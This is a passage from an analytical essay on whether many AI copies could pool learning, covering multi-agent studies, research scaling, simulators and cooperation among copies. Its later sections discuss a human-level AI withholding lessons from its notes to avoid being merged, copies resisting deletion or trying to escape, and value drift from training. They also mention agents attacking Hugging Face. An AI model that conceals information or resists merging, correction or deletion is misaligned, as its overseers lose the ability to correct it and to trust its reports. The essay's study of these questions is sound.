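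Debate also made the copies more alike. Without it, 30 copies produced about as much variety on hard arithmetic problems as six independent copies, but with debate, only as much as 1.8. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies produced hardly more variety than a single copy.

In most of these tests, every copy had the same information, so no copy could tell the others anything they couldn't have worked out themselves. The company's 1,000 programmers would have more to share after a year, because each would have learned different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a simple version of that situation. Five copies of the small Llama model had to choose among four candidates, and each copy saw only some of the evidence. The evidence that all five saw favoured the wrong candidate, but the rest of the evidence, when combined, pointed to the right one.

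A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. The five debating copies did so 18.2 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In 94 per cent of cases, at least one copy failed to mention something that only it had seen. A stronger model would probably share more, but the experiment shows that a group can have all the evidence it needs and still choose wrongly. A group of specialists would face this problem whenever a solution required combining what several of them knew.

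### Making the copies differ

An owner can reduce shared mistakes by making the copies less alike. They will become less alike anyway if they learn from different work. A language model has also learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so instructions can bring out different ways of thinking even in new copies.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents that differed in several ways could match or outperform 16 identical ones. To test the effect of instructions alone, the researchers drew all the agents from the same three small models, but gave every agent in some groups the same persona and the agents in other groups different ones. Different personas raised the accuracy of votes by 0.8 to 6.3 points on two sets of mathematics and science questions. On the science questions, four agents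 with different personas scored 85.7 per cent, slightly more than 16 with the same persona.

More disagreement among voters does not always make their vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made one model choose its words more randomly, its copies disagreed more, but the vote did not improve because the additional answers were mostly wrong. They also built voting groups from five different models. The best group had a correlation of only 0.37 and scored 83.2 per cent, but its strongest member scored 86.8 per cent alone. Combining different models worked much better for numerical estimates, where five small models together made smaller errors than the best of the five did alone.

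Experience should produce more useful differences between copies than random wording or an invented persona, since a copy that has spent ten years on payment systems knows something the others don't. But the same differences make it harder to pool what the copies have learned by merging them. If the merge succeeds, all the copies have the same weights again and tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a year of separate work lowers the correlation between 1,000 programmers to 0.3, and merging raises it back to 0.8. Each programmer now knows more, but as advisers the group is equivalent to 1.25 independent programmers instead of 3.3. An owner might accept that if each merged programmer was right far more often. The owner could also keep some copies unmerged to review the others' work, but those reviewers would lack the pooled knowledge.

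### Dividing the work

Large jobs usually have many different parts, and each copy can take one. How well this works depends on whether the parts can be done separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, giving both the same tools and total amount of computing.

On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than single agents. On web research, the best kind of team scored 9.2 per cent higher. But on a planning task in which each step limited the next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than single agents. Each member had only part of the budget and used some of it to send messages. Agents that worked separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, and those whose work was checked by a coordinator multiplied them 4.4 times.

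Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could succeed more than 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a strong agent makes fewer mistakes for other agents to correct and has more correct answers that discussion could change for the worse.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a general reason why teams may add little. A message can contain only what its sender worked out from the information it had. If one agent has all that information and uses it perfectly, it can do anything the team can, without losing information in messages. With equal budgets for thinking, one agent matched or beat teams in most of the paper's tests. In one test with a DeepSeek model, a single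 agent correctly answered 38.3 per cent of questions that required combining four facts, while five kinds of team correctly answered between 30.3 and 33.2 per cent.

Teams running on Gemini 2.5 Pro were an exception in another test, scoring up to 66 per cent compared with 60 per cent for one agent, though Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget controls could make teams look better than they were. They also expect teams to become competitive when one agent has too much material in its context to use it well, which would often be the case for 1,000 copies with years of records.

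Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and vote on the answer. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that had several attempts or a similar budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical checks of claims about teams, so the average probably understates how well teams perform.

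Equal-budget comparisons also leave out time. If 1,000 copies finish a job in a day, one copy with the same budget might need nearly three years. An owner in a hurry could reasonably choose the 1,000 copies even if the single copy would eventually do slightly better.

### More researchers, less output each

Economists often describe the effect of adding researchers by assuming that output grows in proportion to

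*N*^*λ*,

where *N* is the number of researchers. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. A lower value means that they increasingly duplicate each other's work or compete for the same ideas.

| Value of *λ* | Output with 1,000 times as many researchers | Output with 1 million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 31,600 times |
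| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 5.6 times | 32 times |

At *λ* = 0.5, a million researchers produce a thousand times as much as one. On average, each produces a thousandth of what a lone researcher would, so most of the group's effort is redundant.

Nobody knows the right value for AI copies. They might duplicate less work than people because they could share results immediately and would have no reason to compete for credit. But copies that think alike will tend to try the same promising idea first, so someone would have to assign them different approaches.

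History is of little help in estimating *λ*. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported an unpublished count of major advances between 1800 and 2000. The number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. If so, total output did not rise, which would suggest that *λ* is close to zero.

Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had been much harder than the last. The physicist also doubted that science would progress as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. A count over two centuries can't separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems, and *λ* describes only the first.

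If *λ* is below 1, speeding up researchers raises output more than increasing their number by the same factor. A group that thinks ten times as fast does everything ten times as fast, including reading each other's results, so its output rises tenfold as long as nothing outside the group slows it down. Ten times as many researchers at the original speed produce only about three times as much if *λ* is 0.5.

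This affects the choice between Dean's 440,000 copies at 4.5 times human speed and his 1,000 copies at 135 times. The larger group does far more thinking in total, but if output equals speed times *N*^0.5, the smaller group produces about 43 per cent more. The larger group produces more only if *λ*, the exponent on *N*, is above about 0.56. An owner who cared about discoveries rather than total hours of work might therefore run far fewer copies than the hardware could support.

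Reports from AI companies show how much agents work, but not how much they add. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth.

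If an agent's workday had been worth as much as a researcher's, the organisation would have had 4.1 workdays of effort for each one it had before, and at *λ* = 0.5 its output would have roughly doubled. But an agent's workday was probably worth less, because over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI reports that its researchers wrote more code and ran more experiments, and it believes agents are meaningfully speeding up research. But it says overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because computing power and the hardest tasks to automate become bottlenecks. It gives no measure of total research output, so we can't estimate *λ* from its figures. The number of experiments is a poor substitute, since the company's computing power had also grown.

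### A large workforce or a superhuman mind?

Some people doubt that any number of ordinary minds could equal an exceptional one. In 1999, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves with advice from several strong young players. The World team was surely better than its average member, and Kasparov said he had put more effort into the game than into any other, but he still won.

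The doubters are right about problems that an ordinary mind has no chance of solving. By the formula for repeated attempts, a million such minds working separately have no chance either. The doubters are also right in practice if one of the minds finds the answer but nobody recognises it. The commenter who counted scientific advances thought recognition was the main obstacle in human science. The commenter wrote that the world may have 1,000 times as many composers as in Mozart's day but doesn't have 1,000 Mozarts, because people can notice and spread only so much new work.

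A group of copies can solve a problem that a single attempt would almost never solve, if the group can break the problem into steps and check each one. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a copy has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. One copy that attempts the whole proof without checking will succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries. If ten copies attempt each step and a computer checks their answers before they continue, the group has a 91 per cent chance of finishing, using at most 1,000 attempts at single steps.

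This assumes that somebody knows what the steps are. In many great discoveries, finding the right steps was the hard part, and an exceptional mind may be exceptional because it can see them. Copies could also search for ways to divide the problem, but they would need a way to tell a promising division from a useless one before working on it for years. Whether ordinary minds can achieve depth this way probably depends on how often they can check partial progress.

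Even if the doubters are right about what ordinary minds can do directly, a large enough group of such minds might eventually build an exceptional one, as Bostrom expected. The copies could then be very important, but the improvement would come from redesign rather than accumulated learning.

The standard of comparison also matters. The accumulation argument only requires the copies to surpass any individual, which well-run companies already do at many kinds of work. Bostrom counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if it outperforms today's best collectives, so a million copies that merely worked like a large, competent company would not qualify.

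Suppose there are ten million human researchers, the copies are as good as the average one, and *λ* is 0.5. If we treat each group as a single research community, a million copies at human speed would produce about a third as much as the human researchers. At ten times human speed, they would produce about three times as much. That would be a huge change for science, but it hardly seems enough to count as vastly outperforming humanity, especially if the gain was limited to research. To meet Bostrom's standard, the copies would need to be much faster or more numerous, or pooled learning would have to make each of them much better than the average researcher.

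In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Since there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them, one mind can be far ahead of another in some respects and behind in others.

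On this view, a million copies could be superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at forecasting. A computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, so one success among thousands of attempts is enough. In forecasting, nobody can pick out the best answer in advance, and the copies might be little more useful than one independent adviser.

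## How much can be learned without waiting for the world?

A copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a person still has to wait a year to learn whether its forecast of next year's sales was right. Running more copies at higher speed multiplies the amount of thinking, but the accumulation argument also depends on their work supplying new lessons about as fast as they can absorb them. Some fields come close to this, while others fall far short.

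### Games with a perfect simulator

The clearest successes come from games, where a computer can generate experience as fast as its processors allow. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, began with random moves and learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a neural network gave a probability for every move in a position and an estimate of the final result. The program used these to guide a search of 800 simulated continuations before choosing each move. After the game, DeepMind trained the network to better predict the moves the search had preferred and the actual result. The improved network then guided later searches better.

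AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, which 5,000 specialised chips generated in nine hours. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, at a time when chess programs had already been better than any human for years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72.

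OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes on a map they can only partly see. According to OpenAI (2019), it gained about 45,000 years of playing experience in ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

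The 45,000 years of play came from running many games at once, each at about half normal speed because the computers could then handle slightly more than twice as many. OpenAI averaged 250 years of play a day, which at that speed takes something like 180,000 simultaneous games. The system averaged the gradients from up to 1,536 processors, so all the games trained one network. Parallel experience, pooled after every training step, was therefore enough to produce a superhuman player of one game.

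But OpenAI Five learned from more than ten thousand times as much play as a professional would get by practising eight hours a day for ten years, which comes to little more than three years in total. A human-level AI that learned as efficiently as a person should need far less. OpenAI Five was also narrow, since it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI spent several weeks training versions with up to 25, which reached about the top 5 per cent of players but did not reach professional standard in time for the match.

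### Where else a computer can keep score

Chess and Dota 2 have exact rules and unambiguous results, and simulating them takes little compute. AlphaZero could work out the position after any series of moves without waiting for an opponent. OpenAI Five had a harder problem, because a game of Dota 2 is won or lost only after about 20,000 decisions. Its developers added smaller rewards along the way, such as for collecting resources.

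Formally checked mathematics meets the same conditions. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical rules. A failed attempt uses only computing time. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove it in 2050.

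The proof has about 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the result. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof covers only six weeks, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody had to wait for laboratory results or customer feedback before continuing the work.

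A single proof doesn't test accumulated learning, and Claude did not work alone. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not fully mastered. But the checker offers a way to accumulate learning. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* (e15) describes verified proofs as high-quality training material for the next generation of models. An AI mathematician could in principle generate its own training data for years without anyone supplying more.

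A checker can still score the wrong thing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the claim stated in its file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. Two independent tools checked whether the two matched for Alpöge's proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team found a mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The team's leader still thinks the code solves the problem. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting or a proof illuminating, so mathematicians still have to judge that.

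Programming only partly meets the conditions. A program can pass or fail its tests in seconds, but learning whether customers like it may take months, and learning whether its design was sound may take years.

So it matters whether skill learned in checkable fields carries over to other fields. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that it doesn't carry very far, so that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods to work for anything "you can definitely test". Both could be right, because nobody can test a wedding plan thousands of times on the same guests.

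### When thinking is only part of the job

Most work mixes thinking with steps that thought cannot hurry. A machine has to finish a part, a customer has to reply, or cells have to grow. Let the whole task take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share spent thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, that share shrinks to *p*/*s*, while the other 1 − *p* stays as it was. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the task as a whole speeds up by

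1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This applies Amdahl's law, which Sotala used for extra processors, to faster thought. If a job takes ten days, nine spent thinking and one on an experiment, *p* is 0.9. A mind 100 times as fast does the thinking in a little over two hours but still waits a day for the experiment. The whole job gets done 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or 9.2, times as fast. Infinitely fast thought would raise this only to 10.

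| Share of the task that is thinking | 10 times faster thought | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The one-day experiment would last 100 subjective days for the fast mind. If it did such jobs back to back for a calendar year, it would live through 100 subjective years but get only 9.2 times as many experimental results as a person. Multiplying copies, speed and time counts all 100 years as experience, which greatly overstates how much the mind could have learned from this kind of work.

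### A chamber where a year passes every day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern asks what a chamber from a Japanese cartoon would be good for. A year passes inside it for every day outside, so a scientist could enter on Monday and come out on Tuesday with a year's work done.

The scientist would also be a year older, so the chamber wouldn't give them any more working time over a lifetime. Nothing goes in or out until the door opens, so if a laptop breaks or a project needs one email from a colleague, the work may stop for the rest of the year. A team might spend the year on an approach that any outsider would have told them was wrong. Gwern sees some uses for people in a race, such as a hedge fund that wants to finish its research first, but doubts that the chamber would change the world.

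A brain emulation running 365 times as fast as a person might seem to be in the same position. Gwern gives four reasons why it would do better:

- It can communicate while it works. A web page that loads in one second would keep it waiting for six subjective minutes, which is much better than a year. It can also switch to another task in the meantime, or slow itself down.
- It draws on the world's power stations and factories, while people in the chamber would have to bring all their food and equipment.
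- It can obtain new resources as it needs them, and it has options that people lack, such as making copies of itself.
- It doesn't age biologically. It could earn twelve doctorates without using up the best years of its life, though Hanson's argument about inflexible minds would still apply.

The chamber has one advantage over a fast mind, which is that it speeds up everything inside it, including experiments. Gwern suggests using it to mature wine, or to test in about 28 years whether a clock would work for 10,000. An emulation could think about wine 365 times as fast, but the wine would still take the usual time to mature.

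### Medicine

As Gwern points out, nobody inside the chamber could run a drug trial on outside patients. An emulation could, but the patients' bodies would respond at their usual pace. If a treatment takes ten years to develop, with four years of design and analysis and six of experiments and trials, researchers who thought 100 times as fast would finish in just over six years, a speedup of only 1.7 times.

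Enrolling more patients might cut some of those six years. If researchers need to observe 500 heart attacks to compare two drugs, and 5 per cent of the patients have one each year, they need about 10,000 patient-years. They can follow 1,000 patients for ten years or 10,000 patients for one. The delay here arises because heart attacks are rare, and an organisation with enough money and staff can largely avoid it.

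Adding patients to a trial doesn't speed up a slow process. If a drug damages the liver only after eight years of use, a one-year trial with a million patients won't reveal the damage. Researchers might discover a blood test that gives early warning, but to know that it predicts liver damage, they would first have to compare its results with what happened to patients eight years later. They might avoid the wait if someone had kept old blood samples with good medical records. Once they had confirmed that the test worked, later trials could use it and finish sooner.

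### Speed and economic growth

Hanson thinks that emulations' ability to run faster than people "should not much increase growth", and he lists the idea that fast minds would transform growth among "growth myths". He still expects the emulations' economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, but also because competition would be stronger and computers would matter more.

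Speed may add so little partly because he assumes that an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed. The economy then gets the same total labour from its hardware whether it runs a few fast workers or many slow ones. But the claim is about economic growth, not how much one mind can learn. An economy that doubled every few weeks would also build laboratories very quickly, so researchers would no longer have to wait for equipment, though mice would age no faster than they do now.

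Physical work can also go faster than human pace. Small limbs can move back and forth faster than large ones, and Hanson calculates that the natural body for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be about a millimetre tall. Such an emulation could assemble tiny devices at roughly its own pace. A journey across a city would seem very slow to it, so he expects these emulations to make most things locally.

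Sutskever was less definite when Patel asked him about rapid growth from AI that learns on the job. He saw strong economic pressure to use such efficient workers everywhere, but noted that the world is large and its parts move at different speeds. He also expected faster growth in countries with friendlier rules. Some of the delay in medicine comes from rules rather than biology, and a government could shorten that part.

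### Better experiments and better simulators

With more time to think, a faster thinker might need fewer experiments than a slower one, whereas applying Amdahl's law assumes that both run the same ones. Suppose 1,024 explanations fit the known facts, and each experiment gives a yes or no after a month. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 512 months on average, or nearly 43 years. If the researcher can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten months are enough. If the researcher can plan all ten experiments in advance and run them side by side, the answer comes after one month.

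An experiment with a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so narrowing 1,024 possibilities to one takes at least ten such experiments, however fast or long an AI thinks. An experiment that measures many things at once can rule out more, so better instruments could reduce the number of experiments needed.

AlphaZero gives some evidence that good judgement can replace a lot of trial and error. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero succeeded with far fewer positions because its neural network directed the search towards the most promising moves. But it learned that judgement from 44 million games, which gave perfectly reliable results without real-world experiments. A medical researcher would have to develop similar judgement from old records and a modest number of trials.

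Current training methods also get little from each attempt. Sutskever told Patel that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single grade for the outcome. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece learns from the mistake before the game is over. Sutskever thinks value functions would make training more efficient, but he sees a more basic problem: models generalise much worse than people. An AI that learned as well as a person would have overcome that problem, so the weakness of today's methods is little evidence of how well it would learn from its experiments.

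Software research still involves some waiting. The 70-day training run in the earlier example would still take 70 days if the researchers thought a thousand times faster, and the supply of computing power would limit how many such runs they could do at once.

If real experiments are slow, a fast mind might build a simulator and practise there. OpenAI acknowledged that its methods needed amounts of experience that can be impractical to get outside a game or simulation, but it cited a robot hand as a reason for optimism. The hand's control program learned to turn a block entirely in simulation, and then did so on a physical robot. Simulated practice can therefore carry over to the real world, at least for one skill governed by fairly well-understood physics.

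Faithful simulations, however, need a lot of computing. Even in Dota 2, drawing the images that human players see would have multiplied the computing needed many times. Berner and colleagues gave the program tables of numbers instead, and noted that these left out some small details that people can see. A human body is far more complicated than a video game. A simulator that includes only what researchers already know about a drug cannot reveal an unknown danger to the liver. One that calculated the body's chemistry from basic physics might, but it would need far more computing, and researchers would have to check it against real patients before relying on it.

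Simulators also go out of date. The publisher of Dota 2 changed the game from time to time, and the AI's developers changed their own system as well. Over ten months they performed what they called "surgery" more than twenty times, adapting the trained network so that it could continue without starting again. They moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, which they could do because the new version was itself a perfect simulator of the game they had to play. When a market or a virus changes, somebody has to measure the change before a simulator can be updated.

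### Filling the wait

A mind can work on something else while it waits for an experiment to finish. In the ten-day job, the mind at 100 times human speed thinks for about two hours and then waits a day, so it could keep about a dozen such jobs going at once. If the laboratory could run 100 times as many experiments, the mind would produce 100 times as much as a person who also filled every wait with other work.

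Gwern compares this with what happened when computer processors stopped getting much faster and manufacturers put several on each chip, so that computers did many things at once instead of one thing faster. A mind could similarly work in a dozen fields without wasting time, but each job would still take 26 hours. A discovery that required 100 such jobs in sequence would take more than three months, however many other projects the mind completed meanwhile. Separate copies might do the dozen jobs better than one copy that switched between them, because today's agents have done poorly when they kept the histories of different tasks together.

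Patel's proposal for pooling what copies learn across the economy does not depend on speed, because copies running at human speed could gather real experience in every workplace at the same time. When he put the idea to Sutskever, Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company become productive within about six months. If a quarter of that time is spent waiting for colleagues and results, even an infinitely fast learner would need about six weeks, but a thousand such learners could learn a thousand jobs in that time.

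The same approach would work very well for rare cases. A doctor who sees 3,000 different patients a year would see a disease that affects one in 100,000 people about once in 33 years. Ten thousand copies, each seeing as many patients as the doctor, would together see 300 cases a year. If the copies could share their records, each would learn from more cases of the disease than any human doctor had seen first-hand.

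Those records would show only what the copies had tried. Since copies of one model tend to make the same choices, all 300 patients might receive the same drug, and nobody would learn whether another would have worked better. Even in a game, the developers of OpenAI Five had to create variety deliberately, by randomising the characters and equipment and making the program play a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. In medicine, the owner could have the copies choose at random between treatments that doctors consider equally good, if patients and regulators agreed.

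With 10,000 clinics, the copies could quickly find enough patients for such a trial. But if a treatment takes five years to show its full effect, and each trial depends on the result of the one before, they could complete only four trials in twenty years.

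## Would the copies keep the same goals and work together?

The company's 1,000 programmers can pool what they learn only if they cooperate. The payment expert has to report its lessons truthfully, including its mistakes. The others have to accept those lessons even when their own experience suggests otherwise. If the owner merges the copies, or replaces most of them with duplicates of the best one, they also have to put up with the end of their separate lives. The owner could merge or replace them without asking, since they are files on its computers. But a human-level AI that wanted to stay separate would be capable of leaving its best lessons out of its notes.

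### The copy clan

Bostrom expected copies to cooperate far better than people do. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, he blames many of the inefficiencies of human organisations on the members of large groups almost never having exactly the same goals. He thought a "copy clan", his name for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem.

Sotala explains the advantage with the economist Mancur Olson's work on free riding. Suppose a copy needs an hour to write up a lesson that will save each of the other 999 copies one minute. The group would lose 60 minutes and save 999. But a copy that cares only about its own time won't write the lesson, because it would lose an hour and get nothing back. If every copy reasons this way, none of them gets the lessons, which together would have saved each copy far more than an hour. Copies that cared only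 about the group's total output would write up such lessons without being rewarded or watched.

However, Bostrom's definition assumes a common goal, which copying a mind does not guarantee. If the original wants the company's software to work, its copies all want the same thing, but if it wants to survive, each copy wants its own survival. A commenter in *Where do selfish values come from?* compares this to a file offset, a number that marks where some data begins on a disc. On another computer with different files, the same number points to different data.

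Brain emulations would presumably inherit self-interested goals from the people scanned, and Sotala grants that they might cooperate no better than people do now. He thinks designers could build other digital minds without self-interest. A mind has to exist to pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it some reason to preserve itself, but that reason is weak when a thousand other minds are pursuing the same goal.

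Even selfish copies might cooperate at first. A copy that knows the others will reason exactly as it does can expect them to make the same choice it does about whether to share. That expectation would be much less reliable after the copies had spent ten years doing different work.

Some minds might not object to ending if other copies went on. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines 100 identical copies of a simulation whose operator is running out of money. The operator can keep one copy for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose them all. On average one copy survives either way, but the author prefers the certain survivor and guesses that most people would. Anyone who shares that preference cares more about whether any copy survives than about how many do. But those copies were identical, whereas the payment expert's ten years of memories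 exist nowhere else, and a merge might keep only part of them.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour copies willing to die for their group's shared aims. He calls a group of such related emulations a superorganism.

Copies of one emulation have the same loyalties at first, but different experiences may change their values. A group whose members accept deletion can prevent this by running each copy for a limited time and replacing it before its values change. The group first thoroughly tests the saved version used to make the copies, with staged situations and direct inspection of the software.

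Willingness to be deleted also makes the group more productive. It can use short-lived workers like Hanson's spurs, which are copied from an emulation at its most alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, copy the best performers to make the next generation, and delete the others, who would try to escape if they cared about themselves.

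Market competition then favors groups of self-sacrificing emulations. Owners keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covers the rent of its hardware. If a self-concerned emulation earns $10 for an hour of computer time and a self-sacrificing one earns $11, the second kind can bid the rent up to $11, and the first can no longer afford to run. A country could forbid such groups, but Shulman expects emulation economies to double in weeks, so a country that allowed them might soon be far richer and better armed than one that did not.

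Shulman does not think willingness to accept deletion is rare. Some people identify with anyone psychologically continuous with them. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. But as Shulman acknowledges, the survey question concerned a person's successor, whereas a copy facing deletion has to care about its siblings.

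Superorganisms would make some dangers worse. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of a single saved state, perhaps one for each of the other residents, and replace each copy before its opinions changed. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Superorganisms would also be less deterred by the losses of war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90 per cent of the attackers' own population, citizens who cared about their own survival would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could soon replace the members it lost.

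The same loyalty could solve problems that human governments can't. Two states that distrust each other could send joint teams of inspectors, copied from both sides, to check that neither was building forbidden weapons. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short public messages, and regularly restoring them to a saved state would keep them from taking secrets home. Shulman hoped that arrangements like this could stop a race in which emulations adopt every change that makes them more productive, even changes that risk insanity or alter their values.

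As with spurs, deleting the copies also deletes what they have learned. The next template can keep what one copy learned, but it does not combine the lessons of the thousands the group deleted.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson made much the same objection. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he writes that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation. Copies given different work adapt to it, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. The copy that does best on average across all the jobs may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job.

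Hanson also doubts that a large system could easily keep the same values throughout. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which every part of the system could store using almost no resources. If values are mixed up with the rest of the mind, parts that adapt to local conditions may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson points out that organisms and organisations share values closely only on small scales. For example, the parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a team agrees more than a nation.

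Nor do shared values guarantee coordination. The five Llama copies that did worse than chance at choosing a candidate had no conflicting interests.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. For example, if a copy spends an hour writing a lesson and each of the 999 readers does six seconds of work for it in return, the writer gets about 100 minutes of work for its 60, so even a selfish copy will write the lesson. Emulations could also agree to terms before copying themselves, such as what resources a copy starts with and that it ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Groups of unrelated emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from each other, so extending those rights to copies within a group should take little extra effort.

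In his own picture, all the workers in some range of jobs are copies of one intensely trained emulation. They agree more easily and can coordinate "a bit better", but they remain separate individuals, and he sees no reason to expect much more unity from this on larger scales. *The Age of Em* calls all the copies of one person a clan, in roughly this looser sense. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (Sotala, 2009) had already questioned whether copied minds would stay independent individuals in the long run.

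Hanson and Shulman disagree partly about whether a mind can learn new skills without changing its values. If it can, a large group can stay loyal and still learn from everyone's work. If it can't, the group has to give up some loyalty or some learning. Today's neural networks suggest that Hanson is right that skills and values are hard to separate, because both are stored in the same weights. A copy trained on lists of numbers generated by another copy can even pick up its liking for owls. Hanson and Shulman also disagree about how much contracts can do. Shulman was thinking partly of situations that the law does not reach, such as relations between hostile states or the piracy of valuable minds, where Hanson's remedy of contracts looks weaker.

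Copies could pool much of their learning by selling each other notes, without forming a superorganism. Merging their weights would require more cooperation, and a clan of the kind Hanson describes might refuse.

Cooperation among copies is also different from loyalty to their owner. OpenAI's agents worked together readily when they attacked Hugging Face.

### How values drift, and what merging does to them

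The company's programmers will learn more than facts about payment systems, because training that strengthens whatever worked will also strengthen the habits and priorities that came with it. If customers reward quick repairs, a copy may come to care less about careful ones. The change can be drastic, as with the model that became malicious after training on insecure code.

Merging the copies would correct more of their drift if they drift in different directions than if they all drift the same way. Suppose each year of work moves a copy's values by one unit in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so after 100 years a copy that works alone will typically be about ten units from where it started. If 1,000 copies average their values every year, the random drift shrinks by a factor of √1,000, and the merged mind will typically have moved only about 0.3 units after a century.

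Suppose the work also pushes every copy's goals a tenth of a unit a year in the same direction, because all their customers reward the same shortcut. After a century the goals will have shifted ten units, and averaging will have removed none of that shift. Regular merging would therefore protect a clan from members whose goals drift individually, but not from a pressure that affects every copy.

This example assumes that values can be averaged, which may be too optimistic. Averaging two copies of the two-weight network that had each solved a different problem produced a network that got both problems wrong. Averaging a cautious programmer with a bold one might produce a network that behaves in ways neither of them would. A merging method that preserves one copy's rare lessons could also preserve a dangerous change in that copy's values.

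### What researchers have measured

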